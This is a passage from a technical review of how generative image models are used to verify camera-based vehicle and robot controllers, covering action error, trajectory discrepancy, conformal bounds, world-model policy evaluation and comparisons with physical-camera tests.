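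It can also be easier to show that the action error is small than to show that the projection distance is small. Suppose the controller brakes at 40% on a real frame, and at 30% and 50% on the images generated from two latent vectors in the box. The braking changes continuously as the latent vector moves in a straight line from one to the other, so it must equal 40% somewhere on the way. Two generated images are therefore enough to prove that the action error is zero. A small projection distance requires a latent vector whose image resembles the frame.

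Image distance and action error can rank the same two faults in opposite orders. Suppose one generator makes the sky, which fills the upper half of a 96 by 96 pixel image, too dark by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean distance from the real frame is 0.3 × √4608, or 20.4, but if the controller ignores the sky, the action error is zero. Another generator draws a short lane line on the wrong side of the road. This darkens 20 pixels and brightens 20 others, each by 0.5, so the distance is only 0.5 × √40, or 3.2. But a controller that follows the line steers fully left instead of fully right, which is the largest possible action error.

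A Lipschitz constant is the most that the action can change per unit of image distance. Multiplying it by the image distance would give a bound on the action error. In this example, steering ranges from −1 to 1, and the misplaced line changes the action by 2 over a distance of 3.2, so the constant is at least 0.63. The bound for the dark sky is then at least 12.9, more than six times the steering range.

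### Trajectory discrepancy

The effect of an action error depends on how the vehicle moves afterwards. To measure this effect, engineers can start two runs from the same state, one with the camera and one with the generator, and compare the states step by step. The trajectory discrepancy at step t is ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖, where sₜ is the state in the camera run and ŝₜ is the state in the generator run. Engineers can summarise it by its average or largest value.

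Some systems correct small errors, while others amplify them. If the taxiing aircraft always steers 0.37 degrees too far to one side, it settles half a metre from the centre line, where the steering rule cancels the error. If the gap between two runs of an unstable system grows by 10% at every step, it is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps.

### Low image error with wrong actions

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Geng and colleagues measured image error, action error and trajectory discrepancy on four tasks. Three are simple control games in which the controller balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), drives a weak car up a hill (MountainCar) or swings a pendulum. The fourth, added in the revision, is a braking task in CARLA. The car starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle, at just over 6 metres per second, and must stop within 3.5 metres of it without a collision. All frames are simulated,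 although the paper calls them real.

Two parts of the training loss depend on the controller. The first, the image error, gives more weight to pixels that influence the action. To find these pixels, Geng and colleagues cover one small patch of the image at a time with white and record how much the action changes. Covering a patch that is already white changes nothing, so an empty white background gets a low weight even if a stray dark mark there would change the action. The second, the control-consistency loss, penalises the squared action error directly, with a weight λ.

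The table compares the deterministic generator with a GAN. Image error is the mean squared error per pixel. Trajectory discrepancy is averaged over runs from 20 starting states and expressed as a share of the state range.

| Task | Generator | Image error | Action error | Trajectory discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | GAN | 0.0480 | 0.311 | 3.52% |
| MountainCar | Deterministic, no control loss | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
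| MountainCar | Deterministic, control loss | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07% |
| CartPole | GAN | 0.0273 | 0.064 | 5.49% |
| CartPole | Deterministic, no control loss | 0.0019 | 0.038 | 0.46% |
| CartPole | Deterministic, control loss | 0.0019 | 0.014 | 0.80% |
| Pendulum | GAN | 0.0076 | 0.020 | 0.13% |
| Pendulum | Deterministic, no control loss | 0.0008 | 0.018 | 0.12% |
| Pendulum | Deterministic, control loss | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.08% |
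| Braking | GAN | 0.0254 | 0.123 | 5.26% |
| Braking | Deterministic, no control loss | 0.0077 | 0.026 | 5.28% |
| Braking | Deterministic, control loss | 0.0080 | 0.025 | 4.45% |

On MountainCar, the deterministic generator without the control loss has about a twentieth of the GAN's image error, but its action error is only a fifth lower. That action error, 0.248, is an eighth of the full throttle range, and the runs drift apart almost as much as with the GAN. Adding the control loss made the images slightly worse but cut the action error by a factor of 13 and the trajectory discrepancy by a factor of more than 40. Choosing between the two deterministic generators by image error would therefore favour the one that reproduces the controller's behaviour less accurately. The comparison may understate the value of information about the controller, since both versions used the weighted image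 error.

Action error doesn't reliably predict trajectory discrepancy either. In the braking task, the deterministic generator without the control loss has about a fifth of the GAN's action error, but its runs deviate just as much. Part of the deviation may come from the test itself, because at each step the run with the camera uses the recorded frame whose distance to the obstacle is closest to the current distance.

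The full model's lower discrepancy on this task, 4.45% against 5.26%, is also weak evidence. In a second experiment with the same loss weight, the full model's discrepancy was 3.65%, so its own two results differ about as much as the two designs do. The second experiment also reversed the order of the two deterministic generators on CartPole, so those figures are similarly unstable.

That second experiment varied λ. These are the results for MountainCar:

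| λ | Image error | Action error | Trajectory discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0023 | 0.249 | 3.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.016 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.014 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 0.0143 | 0.013 | 0.06% |

Most of the benefit came from the first small weight. Between λ = 1 and λ = 100, the behaviour hardly improved, while the image error more than quadrupled. The error at λ = 100 was equivalent to changing about 132 pixels from black to white, compared with 21 at λ = 0. Geng and colleagues conclude that the generator at λ = 100 fits the controller rather than the camera, and they use λ = 0.1. Neither behavioural measure would have revealed the problem, because both use the controller that the generator was fitted to. A different controller might depend on the pixels that the generator neglected.

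In its most extreme form, this approach removes images from verification entirely. In *Bridging Dimensions*, an earlier paper from the same group, the surrogate is a small network that learns to imitate the image-based controller by mapping the state directly to an action. A generator that still resembles the camera may have an advantage over such a network, because engineers might be able to reuse the generator with a different controller.

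### From the generator's runs to the camera's

The first version of the paper by Geng and colleagues, from December 2025, used trajectory discrepancy to extend a proof from the generator to the image-based system. The method runs both systems from each of a set of random starting states and records the largest gap between their trajectories each time. A conformal quantile of these gaps gives a bound β, and the largest gap in a new run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The method then enlarges the verified reachable sets by β in every direction.

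Let Rₜ be the verifier's reachable set at step t, which contains ŝₜ for every starting state in the cell under test. If the largest gap in a run is at most β, then sₜ is within β of ŝₜ at every step, so the run with the camera stays inside the reachable sets enlarged by β. For a random starting state, the probability of this is at least 95%. If the enlarged sets also satisfy the safety or goal requirement, any run that stays inside them does too.

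*Bridging Dimensions* also describes a method that enlarges the bounds on the actions instead of the states. Suppose the real state and the surrogate's state both lie in some set at step t, and the verifier has shown that the surrogate's action over that set lies between a and b. If the two systems' actions differ by at most γ, the real action lies between a − γ and b + γ. Applying the equations of motion to every state in the set and every action in this wider range gives a set that contains both next states, so the same argument applies at the next step. However, the sets can grow quickly because γ is added at every step.

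Enlarging the reachable sets by β can reduce the number of cells that the verifier can prove successful. Geng and colleagues measured this loss by recall, which here is the share of successful cells that the verifier can prove successful, rather than a measure of generated images. A cell is successful if all 100 sampled runs from it reach the goal. The paper sometimes describes the classes the other way round, but enlarging a set can only lose proofs, so a fall in recall makes sense only with this definition. Between the generator and the image-based system, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.941 on MountainCar, from 0.929 to 0.646 on the pendulum, and from 0.852 to 0.130 on CartPole.

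A proof still holds after the enlargement only if the original reachable sets satisfy the requirement with a margin greater than β. The margin needed depends on the choice of distance. *Bridging Dimensions* adds up the gaps in all state variables, although they have different units. On CartPole, a gap of 0.1 metres in the cart's position would therefore also extend the range of reachable pole angles by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, which is almost half of the 12 degrees that the revised CartPole task allows. A separate bound for each variable would avoid mixing units, but the permitted 5% error rate would have to be divided among the bounds.

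In *New preprint*, University of Florida ECE's announcement of the first version, the group wrote that it had been able to transfer guarantees to the real image-based system. In the revised paper, Geng and colleagues no longer do this. They state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generator, and they leave a statistical bound on the deviation to future work. The average discrepancies they report cannot replace that bound. If the starting states were drawn at random, the largest gap in each of the 20 test runs could have provided one, because the highest of 20 scores is a valid 95% conformal bound.

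### What the 95% covers

The 95% is an average over starting states, so it doesn't apply to each cell the verifier has proved. Suppose one bound β covers 95% of all starting states, and the verifier proves cells that contain 10% of them. The uncovered 5% could all lie inside the proved cells, leaving half of the supposedly safe starting states without a guarantee. The risk is greatest when recall is low, as on CartPole, because the proved cells contain few starting states.

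*Bridging Dimensions* reduces the problem by computing a separate bound for each region. For the pendulum, it uses 64 regions with 60 runs each. Each region contains 625 of the verifier's cells, so the uncovered 5% of a region could still fill 31 cells completely.

Its first theorem nevertheless states that, with at least 95% probability, the enlarged sets contain the runs from every starting state in the region. The conformal bound doesn't support this. Suppose the surrogate is exact for 96% of starting states, while the other 4% lead far outside its reachable sets. With 60 runs, β is the 58th smallest gap, which is zero unless the sample includes at least three bad starts. β is therefore zero in 57% of samples, and in those samples the enlarged sets miss the bad runs. The weaker statement that a new random start is covered with 95% probability is still true.

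The guarantee also stops holding when engineers retrain the controller, since a new controller takes different actions and visits different states. It stops holding when they retrain the surrogate too. *Bridging Dimensions* trains surrogates repeatedly until the measured discrepancy falls below a threshold, which favours samples that happen to give low values. The final bound should therefore come from fresh runs.

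Both papers also assume that the state determines the image. *Bridging Dimensions* tested this assumption by adding random noise to the state before producing the image. The share of safe pendulum cells that its method could prove safe fell from 79% without noise to 67% at a noise level of 0.01 and 53% at 0.1, but almost all the cells it declared safe were still safe. This noise is much milder than a change in weather, though, which can affect every frame of a run in the same direction.

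### Does the generator add anything to direct testing?

Measuring a trajectory discrepancy requires running the image-based system under the controller being tested, and that run already shows whether the vehicle fails. As with bounds on projection distance, 299 safe runs would bound the failure rate without a generator.

One could also score each real run by its largest distance from the verified reachable sets, without pairing it with a generated run. This distance is never more than the trajectory discrepancy, because the generator's run lies inside those sets. The same conformal guarantee would hold even if someone had drawn the sets by hand, because its validity depends only on the real runs. The generator and verifier only determine the shape of the sets.

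*Bridging Dimensions* found, in a comparison with testing alone, that a good shape can still be valuable. The testing method applied conformal prediction directly to the image-based system, using the same regions and runs. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method identified.

| Task | Testing alone | One surrogate, enlarged states | Several surrogates, enlarged states | Several surrogates, enlarged actions |
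|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 47% | 79% | 41% |
| MountainCar | 47% | 72% | 72% | 27% |
| CartPole | 67% | 72% | 75% | 72% |

With several surrogates and enlarged states, the method found more safe cells than testing on all three tasks. At least 97.9% of its positive verdicts were correct, compared with at least 99.2% for testing. Testing probably found fewer safe cells because 60 runs support only one statement about a whole region. If the boundary between safe and unsafe starts passes through the region, testing may have to reject all of it, whereas the verifier can still prove individual cells safe. But this advantage depends on an accurate surrogate. On the pendulum, using a single surrogate or enlarging the action bounds did worse than testing. Training the surrogates also required runs of the image-based system, which a fair comparison of driving time should include.

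The best argument for keeping a generator is that engineers can measure a new controller's action errors without letting it drive, which they can't do for trajectory discrepancies. They can store frames with known states and run any later controller on both the frames and the matching generated images. They could also use the 299 recording sessions suggested for projection distance, scoring each session by its largest action error. The highest score then bounds the new controller's action error in the same way. A proof that tolerates this error would apply even to states and manoeuvres the controller has never encountered, as long as the equations of motion are right.

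This advantage disappears if engineers use the stored sessions to train the controller or the generator, or to choose among controllers, because those sessions no longer resemble new ones. The control-consistency loss makes such reuse harder to avoid because it ties the generator to one controller, and engineers may need to retrain the generator on separate frames for the next controller.

Robot testers have found other ways to combine models with real runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference. This method takes the average outcome of many simulated runs and corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in a small set of matched pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to robot arms, using simulated scenes built by photorealistic 3D reconstruction.

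Pairing real runs with simulated ones can reduce the number of real runs needed. For example, if a vehicle succeeds in 80% of runs, and the simulated outcome differs from the real one in 5% of pairs, equally often in each direction, then a single real outcome has a variance of 0.16, while the difference within a pair has a variance of 0.05. With unlimited additional simulated runs, 100 pairs therefore estimate the success rate as precisely as 320 real runs alone. A vehicle loop with a generator could supply the simulated run in each pair.

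*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids the need for pairs. Its method tests each candidate value μ for the true average outcome by betting against it. For each candidate, the method starts with a wealth of 1 and uses many simulators to choose a stake λ before each real run. If the run's outcome is y, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − μ). If μ is the true average, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method discards every candidate for which the wealth reaches 20. The remaining candidates form an interval that is valid however good or bad the simulators are. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but only real runs count as evidence. In the paper's experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 real runs.

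Simulators can make an estimate of average performance more precise, but even perfect simulators would not reduce the number of real runs needed when the required failure rate is low. Suppose μ is a failure rate of 1% and every run succeeds, so y is always 0. The rules limit the stake so that wealth can never become negative, so each success multiplies wealth by at most 1/0.99. Reaching 20 therefore takes at least 299 successes, the same number as in direct testing.

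### Checking a perception model in a new environment

All of these guarantees weaken when the environment changes. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, ATVA 2025) keeps the original proof and calculates how likely it is that its assumptions still hold. It models how often the vision network returns each possible estimate of the vehicle's state, without using an image generator.

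The method divides the states into tiles and collects images in each. If the network places the vehicle correctly in 150 of 200 images from one tile, a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is about 68% to 81%. The model has intervals like this for the estimates observed in each tile, and a program called a probabilistic model checker finds the combination of frequencies within them that is worst for safety. The method then guarantees, with a chosen confidence in the training data, that a run is safe with at least a stated probability.

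For a new environment, the method collects more runs and uses Bayes' rule to compute a distribution over the frequencies in each tile. The model's validity in a tile is the probability that all the new frequencies lie within the original intervals. If the network is now right only half the time, almost none of the distribution falls within the original interval of 68% to 81%, and the validity is close to zero.

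Peper and colleagues tested this on an artificial navigation task in which the vehicle misjudges the position of its target. Four sets of runs from the original environment had a validity between 0.65 and 0.78. Validity was zero in all ten environments where a constant error was added to the vehicle's estimates of the target's position. These were easy cases, because the vehicle reached its target in at most 51% of runs in each. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, for which they could not tell whether the original guarantee still applied, so they did not test the harder case of a vehicle that still seems to drive normally.

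Peper and colleagues report the median validity over all tiles rather than the minimum, because the minimum often comes from a tile with very little data. But a median of 0.78 allows almost half of the tiles to have a validity of zero, and the vehicle may have to pass through them. Their theorem about new environments requires the whole model to be valid. If the tiles are independent, 95% confidence in all 576 would require a validity of about 99.99% in each. The original model has a similar problem, since the method adjusts its confidence intervals for the number of estimates within a tile but not for the number of tiles.

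Smaller tiles can give a much stronger safety result. In one series of tests, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.036 with tiles one unit wide to 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide. But halving the width quadruples the number of tiles, and each tile needs its own data. Peper and colleagues also applied the method to MountainCar with noisy images, using 1,008 tiles with 100 images in each, and obtained a guarantee of 0.9991 from two starting states near the top of the hill.

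Peper and colleagues announce both offline and online validation in their conference abstract, but they describe and test only the offline kind in the full paper. An online version would have to update the validity from the current run's images, where the true state is usually unknown and most tiles receive few or no observations.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use neural networks to predict online, from the most recent images, the probability that a vehicle will stay safe for a given number of further frames. They do this without a model of the vehicle's motion or its camera. A calibration step adjusts the predictions so that, of the runs given an 80% chance of staying safe, about 80% do. When the images change, the method adapts its safety classifier without new labels. Mao and colleagues found that calibrated probabilities were easier to predict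 over long periods than definite verdicts of safe or unsafe. Such a prediction could trigger a fallback before a failure, but it doesn't show whether the current frame lies within the tolerance of a proof.

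## Tests against physical cameras

Most of the vehicle studies described so far compared generated images with other computer-made images. Researchers can check a verdict reached on generated images only by driving with a physical camera, and few have done this.

### Where the images came from

The table lists the source of the images that each main study used as its reference.

| Study | Source of reference images | Physical camera |
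|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | X-Plane, one 200-metre stretch of runway | No |
| Cai and colleagues | X-Plane for taxiing, CARLA for braking | No |
| *Bridging Dimensions* | Three control games from the Gym software library | No |
| Geng and colleagues | The same three games, and CARLA | No |
| Akinwande and colleagues | X-Plane frames from the taxi study, and CARLA | No |
| Ma and colleagues | X-Plane, CARLA, the drone simulator AirSim and a model car | Yes, for the model car |

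Wong and Kolter's lighting photographs also came from a physical camera, but they don't show the view from a vehicle. Simulators are popular partly because they supply the exact state with every frame. With a physical camera, someone has to measure or label the state.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate [their generator] to the camera it replaces". They list training on real camera data among their next steps.

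### Nine taxi runs

Before starting the proof, Katz and colleagues compared the controller's behaviour on X-Plane frames and on generated images. They first plotted its estimates of position and heading against the true values. For both kinds of image, the estimates followed the true values with similar-looking noise. They then ran the aircraft from nine starting positions across the runway, once with each kind of image. The paths looked alike, and in all 18 runs the aircraft stayed on the runway and settled near the centre line.

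This comparison is useful evidence that the generator reproduces ordinary X-Plane frames well enough for steering. It would probably have revealed a generator that put the centre line in the wrong place. But the paths were compared only by eye, and even if the starting positions had been random, nine safe runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence.

The agreement is also weak evidence about rare images, because the generator was trained on X-Plane frames. A condition the simulator never showed, such as a puddle hiding the centre line, is missing from both sets of runs. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

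### A model car in a miniature city

Ma and colleagues ran the only main study with a physical camera. Their F1Tenth, an open-source racing car at one-tenth scale, had to follow a lane through a miniature city using a front-facing camera.

They started from the generator for their CARLA experiment, which they had trained on 20,000 simulated frames of several towns under different conditions. They then collected 400 images in the miniature city, labelled the car's state in each by hand, and continued training the generator on them. The resulting generator produces greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels from the car's state and ten latent numbers. They first trained the controller to imitate a conventional steering controller, then trained it again with a reward for keeping the verifier's bounds on the car's distance from the lane centre narrow.

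Ma and colleagues report a driving score for this car, in addition to the average image error and the proved lower bound on the probability of staying in the lane. They compute the score from 100 runs of 200 steps, each starting from a random state. A step scores 1 point if the car is at the lane centre, less the farther the car is from the centre, and 0 beyond a set limit.

It is unclear how much of this the physical car did. The text describes the driving test for all the experiments as simulating trajectories. It doesn't give the number of physical runs or compare the proved probability with the share of those runs in which the car stayed in its lane.

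The driving score can't replace that comparison, because a safe run and a failed run can get the same score. A car that stays a tenth of the limit away from the centre for all 200 steps scores 180 points, and so does a car that follows the centre perfectly for 180 steps and spends the other 20 outside its lane.

Ma and colleagues set the same 1-metre limit for both the simulated full-size car and the model car. At one-tenth scale, 1 metre is equivalent to 10 metres on a road, or several lanes, so the figure is presumably in full-size units. In the CARLA data, the car was never more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. A proof that allows up to 1 metre therefore relies on the generator in states absent from its original training data.

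Comparing proved and observed safety would not have been difficult. Suppose the proof puts the probability that the car stays in its lane at 90% or more, but the physical car does so in only 80 of 100 runs from random starts. If the bound were true, the probability of 80 or fewer successes would be about 0.2%, so one of the proof's premises would almost certainly be false. A result of 97 out of 100 would be less informative, because the bound is deliberately cautious and a good controller can do well even on images that the generator doesn't cover.

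Even a successful comparison would not show whether a generative model's output range covers larger camera images. At 128 grey pixels, much of what distinguishes a physical camera's images from a simulator's has disappeared. Ma and colleagues omit the miniature city from their figure of sample images because its images look similar to the CARLA ones.

### Robot policies in video world models

Robotics researchers have made many more physical comparisons. They use video world models to test robot controllers, usually called policies. The policy acts on the predicted images, and a person or program judges from the resulting video whether it completed its task.

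Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team ran one of the largest such comparisons in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team tested eight policies for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For each combination, the video model received the first frame from each of the robot's four cameras and generated eight seconds of video. People judged success. The team ran more than 1,600 physical trials, including later tests with altered scenes.

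The model ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates rose almost in a straight line with the real ones but were consistently too low. The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight line.

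Other groups report similar results. *WorldEval* (2025) found a strong correlation over more than 1,000 physical trials, using a video model trained on 1,400 recorded robot movements. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared 5 physical and 11 generated attempts per policy on each of three tasks. Its improved model matched the real differences between policies better than an earlier one, but both models made the tasks look easier than they were. With only five physical attempts, one different outcome can change a policy's average by up to 20 percentage points.

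Both kinds of bias matter for safety. The Veo model was too pessimistic and the models in *Persistent Robot World Models* were too optimistic, so engineers have no standard correction to apply to a new model.

Correlation doesn't reveal whether a world model consistently overestimates or underestimates failure rates. Suppose three policies fail in 2%, 4% and 6% of real trials, and a world model predicts 1%, 2% and 3%. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real rates and rank the policies correctly, but each is half the true rate. This model is good enough for choosing a policy but could be dangerously wrong about whether the policy is safe. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between predicted and real success rates as its central measure, which suits its purpose of comparing policies.

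The judge can introduce a further bias. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks in five world models and used an automatic judge. When the researchers checked the judge on 48 recordings of a physical robot, 24 successes and 24 failures, it labeled six of the failures as successes and made no other errors. If a judge misses a quarter of failures, a true failure rate of 4% would look like 3% even in a perfect world model.

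Like Wong and Kolter's generator, these video models start from a real image, so they have an easier task than the taxi generator. They still make obvious mistakes. In *WorldGym* (2025), an orange disappeared while a robot was handling it, and another object turned into something else.

### Failures that recur on physical machines

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) did not test whether failures found in world models transfer to real systems, although Akinwande and colleagues cite it as having shown that they do.

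Ward and colleagues trained a world model only on recordings of normal runs by a remotely operated two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The model estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions, and the monitor raises an alarm when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction. On 7 normal and 9 failed runs, the monitor's accuracy averaged 92.0% over 32 random splits of the normal runs. All of the failures, mostly dropped cables, happened on the physical robot, and the study did not try to reproduce any failure found inside the world model. The result supports using world models as run-time monitors, but it is preliminary because the test included only 16 runs.

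The Gemini Robotics team did run the kind of test needed to check the claim. It used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, and gave instructions that were safe or unsafe depending on how the robot carried them out. For example, "pick up the bottle" is ambiguous if one of several bottles is dangerous. The team ran policies on these scenes in the video model, looked for unsafe behaviour, and reproduced some of it with physical objects. These examples show that failures predicted by the video model can also happen physically, but not what share of them would.

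Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured that share for a car, using a conventional simulator. They built a detailed digital copy of a California test track. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops briefly in the road and walks on. They simulated 1,294 variations of the pedestrian's timing, and in 2% of them the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. They then repeated seven of the variations several times each on the real track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

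| Result in simulation | Variations | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe by a small margin | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. Finding such a case by chance would have taken many track runs, so the simulation was an efficient way to look for failures.

The experiment is only indirectly relevant to camera images because the car's software detected obstacles with a laser scanner. Fremont and colleagues also attribute only one of the six unsafe runs, the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. They attribute four to poor planning and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. A simulation with a perfect sensor model could therefore still have been wrong about whether a run was safe.

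### Safe verdicts need more evidence

If a failure recurs once on a physical vehicle, engineers know that the fault is real. A false alarm wastes one test. A few successful repetitions are only weak evidence that the vehicle is safe, because that conclusion also covers all the runs that nobody tries.

Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track. If these had been independent random runs, the true share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. In the unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In two more track runs of the same variation, the distances were 6.36 and 5.73 metres, so a single run would probably have missed the problem.

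Safe verdicts also matter more because there are so many of them. Suppose a simulator predicts failure in 200 of 10,000 situations, and 125 of those predictions are correct. It predicts that the other 9,800 situations are safe, and only 1% of those verdicts, or 98, are wrong. The simulator still misses 98 of the 223 failures, or 44%.

Fremont and colleagues also measured how closely the simulator could reproduce four of the track runs. They entered the pedestrian's actual timing, simulated each run five times, and computed the worst deviation between the car's real and simulated paths. They used the Skorokhod distance, which combines differences in position, in metres, and timing, in seconds. The average distances for the four runs ranged from 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same run. A small enough distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation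 to the track, as a bound on trajectory discrepancy does. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for this.

### Graded admission tests

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (July 2026), Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues propose that a world model should pass a series of tests before anyone counts its results as evidence of safety. They argue that engineers can check a conventional simulator part by part against physics, while a generative model learns its behaviour from data and may be wrong in ways nobody designed. It also learns mostly from actions that human drivers chose, so its predictions are least reliable when the policy under test does something human drivers rarely do.

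The proposal has five levels, and a model must pass each one before it can move to the next.

| Level | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Produce plausible, stable video |
| L1 | Respond differently to different actions |
| L2 | Match real behaviour within declared conditions and a declared length of time, and reject inputs outside them |
| L3 | Allow engineers to tell the model's own errors from the policy's failures |
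| L4 | Predict real outcomes within the declared conditions, as confirmed by physical trials |

A verdict at L0 or L1 has no weight as evidence. From L2 up, it has some validity within the declared conditions, and at L4 it counts as evidence of safety.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They gave each model 400 commands, such as turning left or speeding up, and used a separate network to work out from the generated video what the car had done. Vista's video was closer to real footage by two standard measures of visual quality. But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips and Vista in 33%, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. On average, Epona's path stayed within 1.8 metres of the commanded one for 3.2 seconds, and Vista's for 1.6 seconds. Choosing by visual quality would therefore have selected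 the model that follows commands less well. Two models are too few to show how often this happens.

Neither model passed L2. The test compared each generated path with the command, not with the movement of a physical car, and neither model had to reject unfamiliar inputs. The time limits also come from averages, so many clips left the 1.8-metre band sooner.

The levels are a sensible order of work and make gaps in the evidence easy to identify. By these criteria, the taxi and braking generators would also stop below L2, because nobody has compared their images with a physical camera's and they accept any state and latent vector in the box. L4 is too weak for a safety proof because it requires a correlation between predicted and real outcomes, and a model that predicts half the real failure rate in every case can still have a perfect correlation. Oefinger and colleagues present the levels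 as a first proposal and have not yet tested whether they are sufficient or in the right order.

### A direct test of coverage

None of these studies recorded both how far real frames were from a verified range and how the same runs turned out. A test that recorded both would show whether the coverage premise and the proof's other premises hold in those runs.

Engineers would first fix the controller, the generator, the latent box and the tolerance ε, and complete the proof. They would then drive the vehicle in places that contributed no training images, which for the taxiing aircraft means other runways. A satellite receiver with a correction signal can measure the position. The one on Fremont and colleagues' car was accurate to within about 2 centimetres, much finer than the 17-centimetre cells of the taxi proof. Measuring the heading requires a similarly accurate sensor.

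The record for each run would include the largest projection distance, the largest action error, the conditions, and how close the vehicle came to failure. Each run that starts in the proved set then has one of four results.

| | Vehicle stays safe | Vehicle fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame within ε | Agrees with the proof | Another part of the argument is wrong |
| Some frame outside ε | The proof doesn't apply, but the controller coped | The missing images may have caused the failure |

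The proof rules out a failure in the top row, so if one occurred, it would have to come from an error in the equations of motion, the measured state or the verification software. In the bottom row, engineers should repeat the search for the nearest image with more restarts before attributing the problem to the generator.

Runs on the same runway share its markings and surface, so the number of runways matters more than the number of runs. If every run on 59 randomly chosen runways stays within ε, engineers can be 95% confident that the same would happen on at least 95% of similar runways. They would need to repeat the runs in each season and report each season's results separately.

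A new camera needs a paired comparison, because if engineers changed the camera and the runway together, they couldn't tell which one had increased the distances. They can mount the old and new cameras side by side, capture the same scene at the same moment, and correct for the small difference in position.

The test should also include frames that the generator ought not to match, such as runway images with the centre line painted over. If these fall within ε, the tolerance is so large that a frame may count as covered even though it lacks the information the controller needs to steer.

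A test at 59 sites would be expensive but feasible. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, visiting each site once would take 472 person-days, plus travel. A first test could be much smaller. Ma and colleagues' work on a model car already includes a camera, a generator and a proof, and researchers could change the lamps, road surfaces and buildings in a miniature city in an afternoon.
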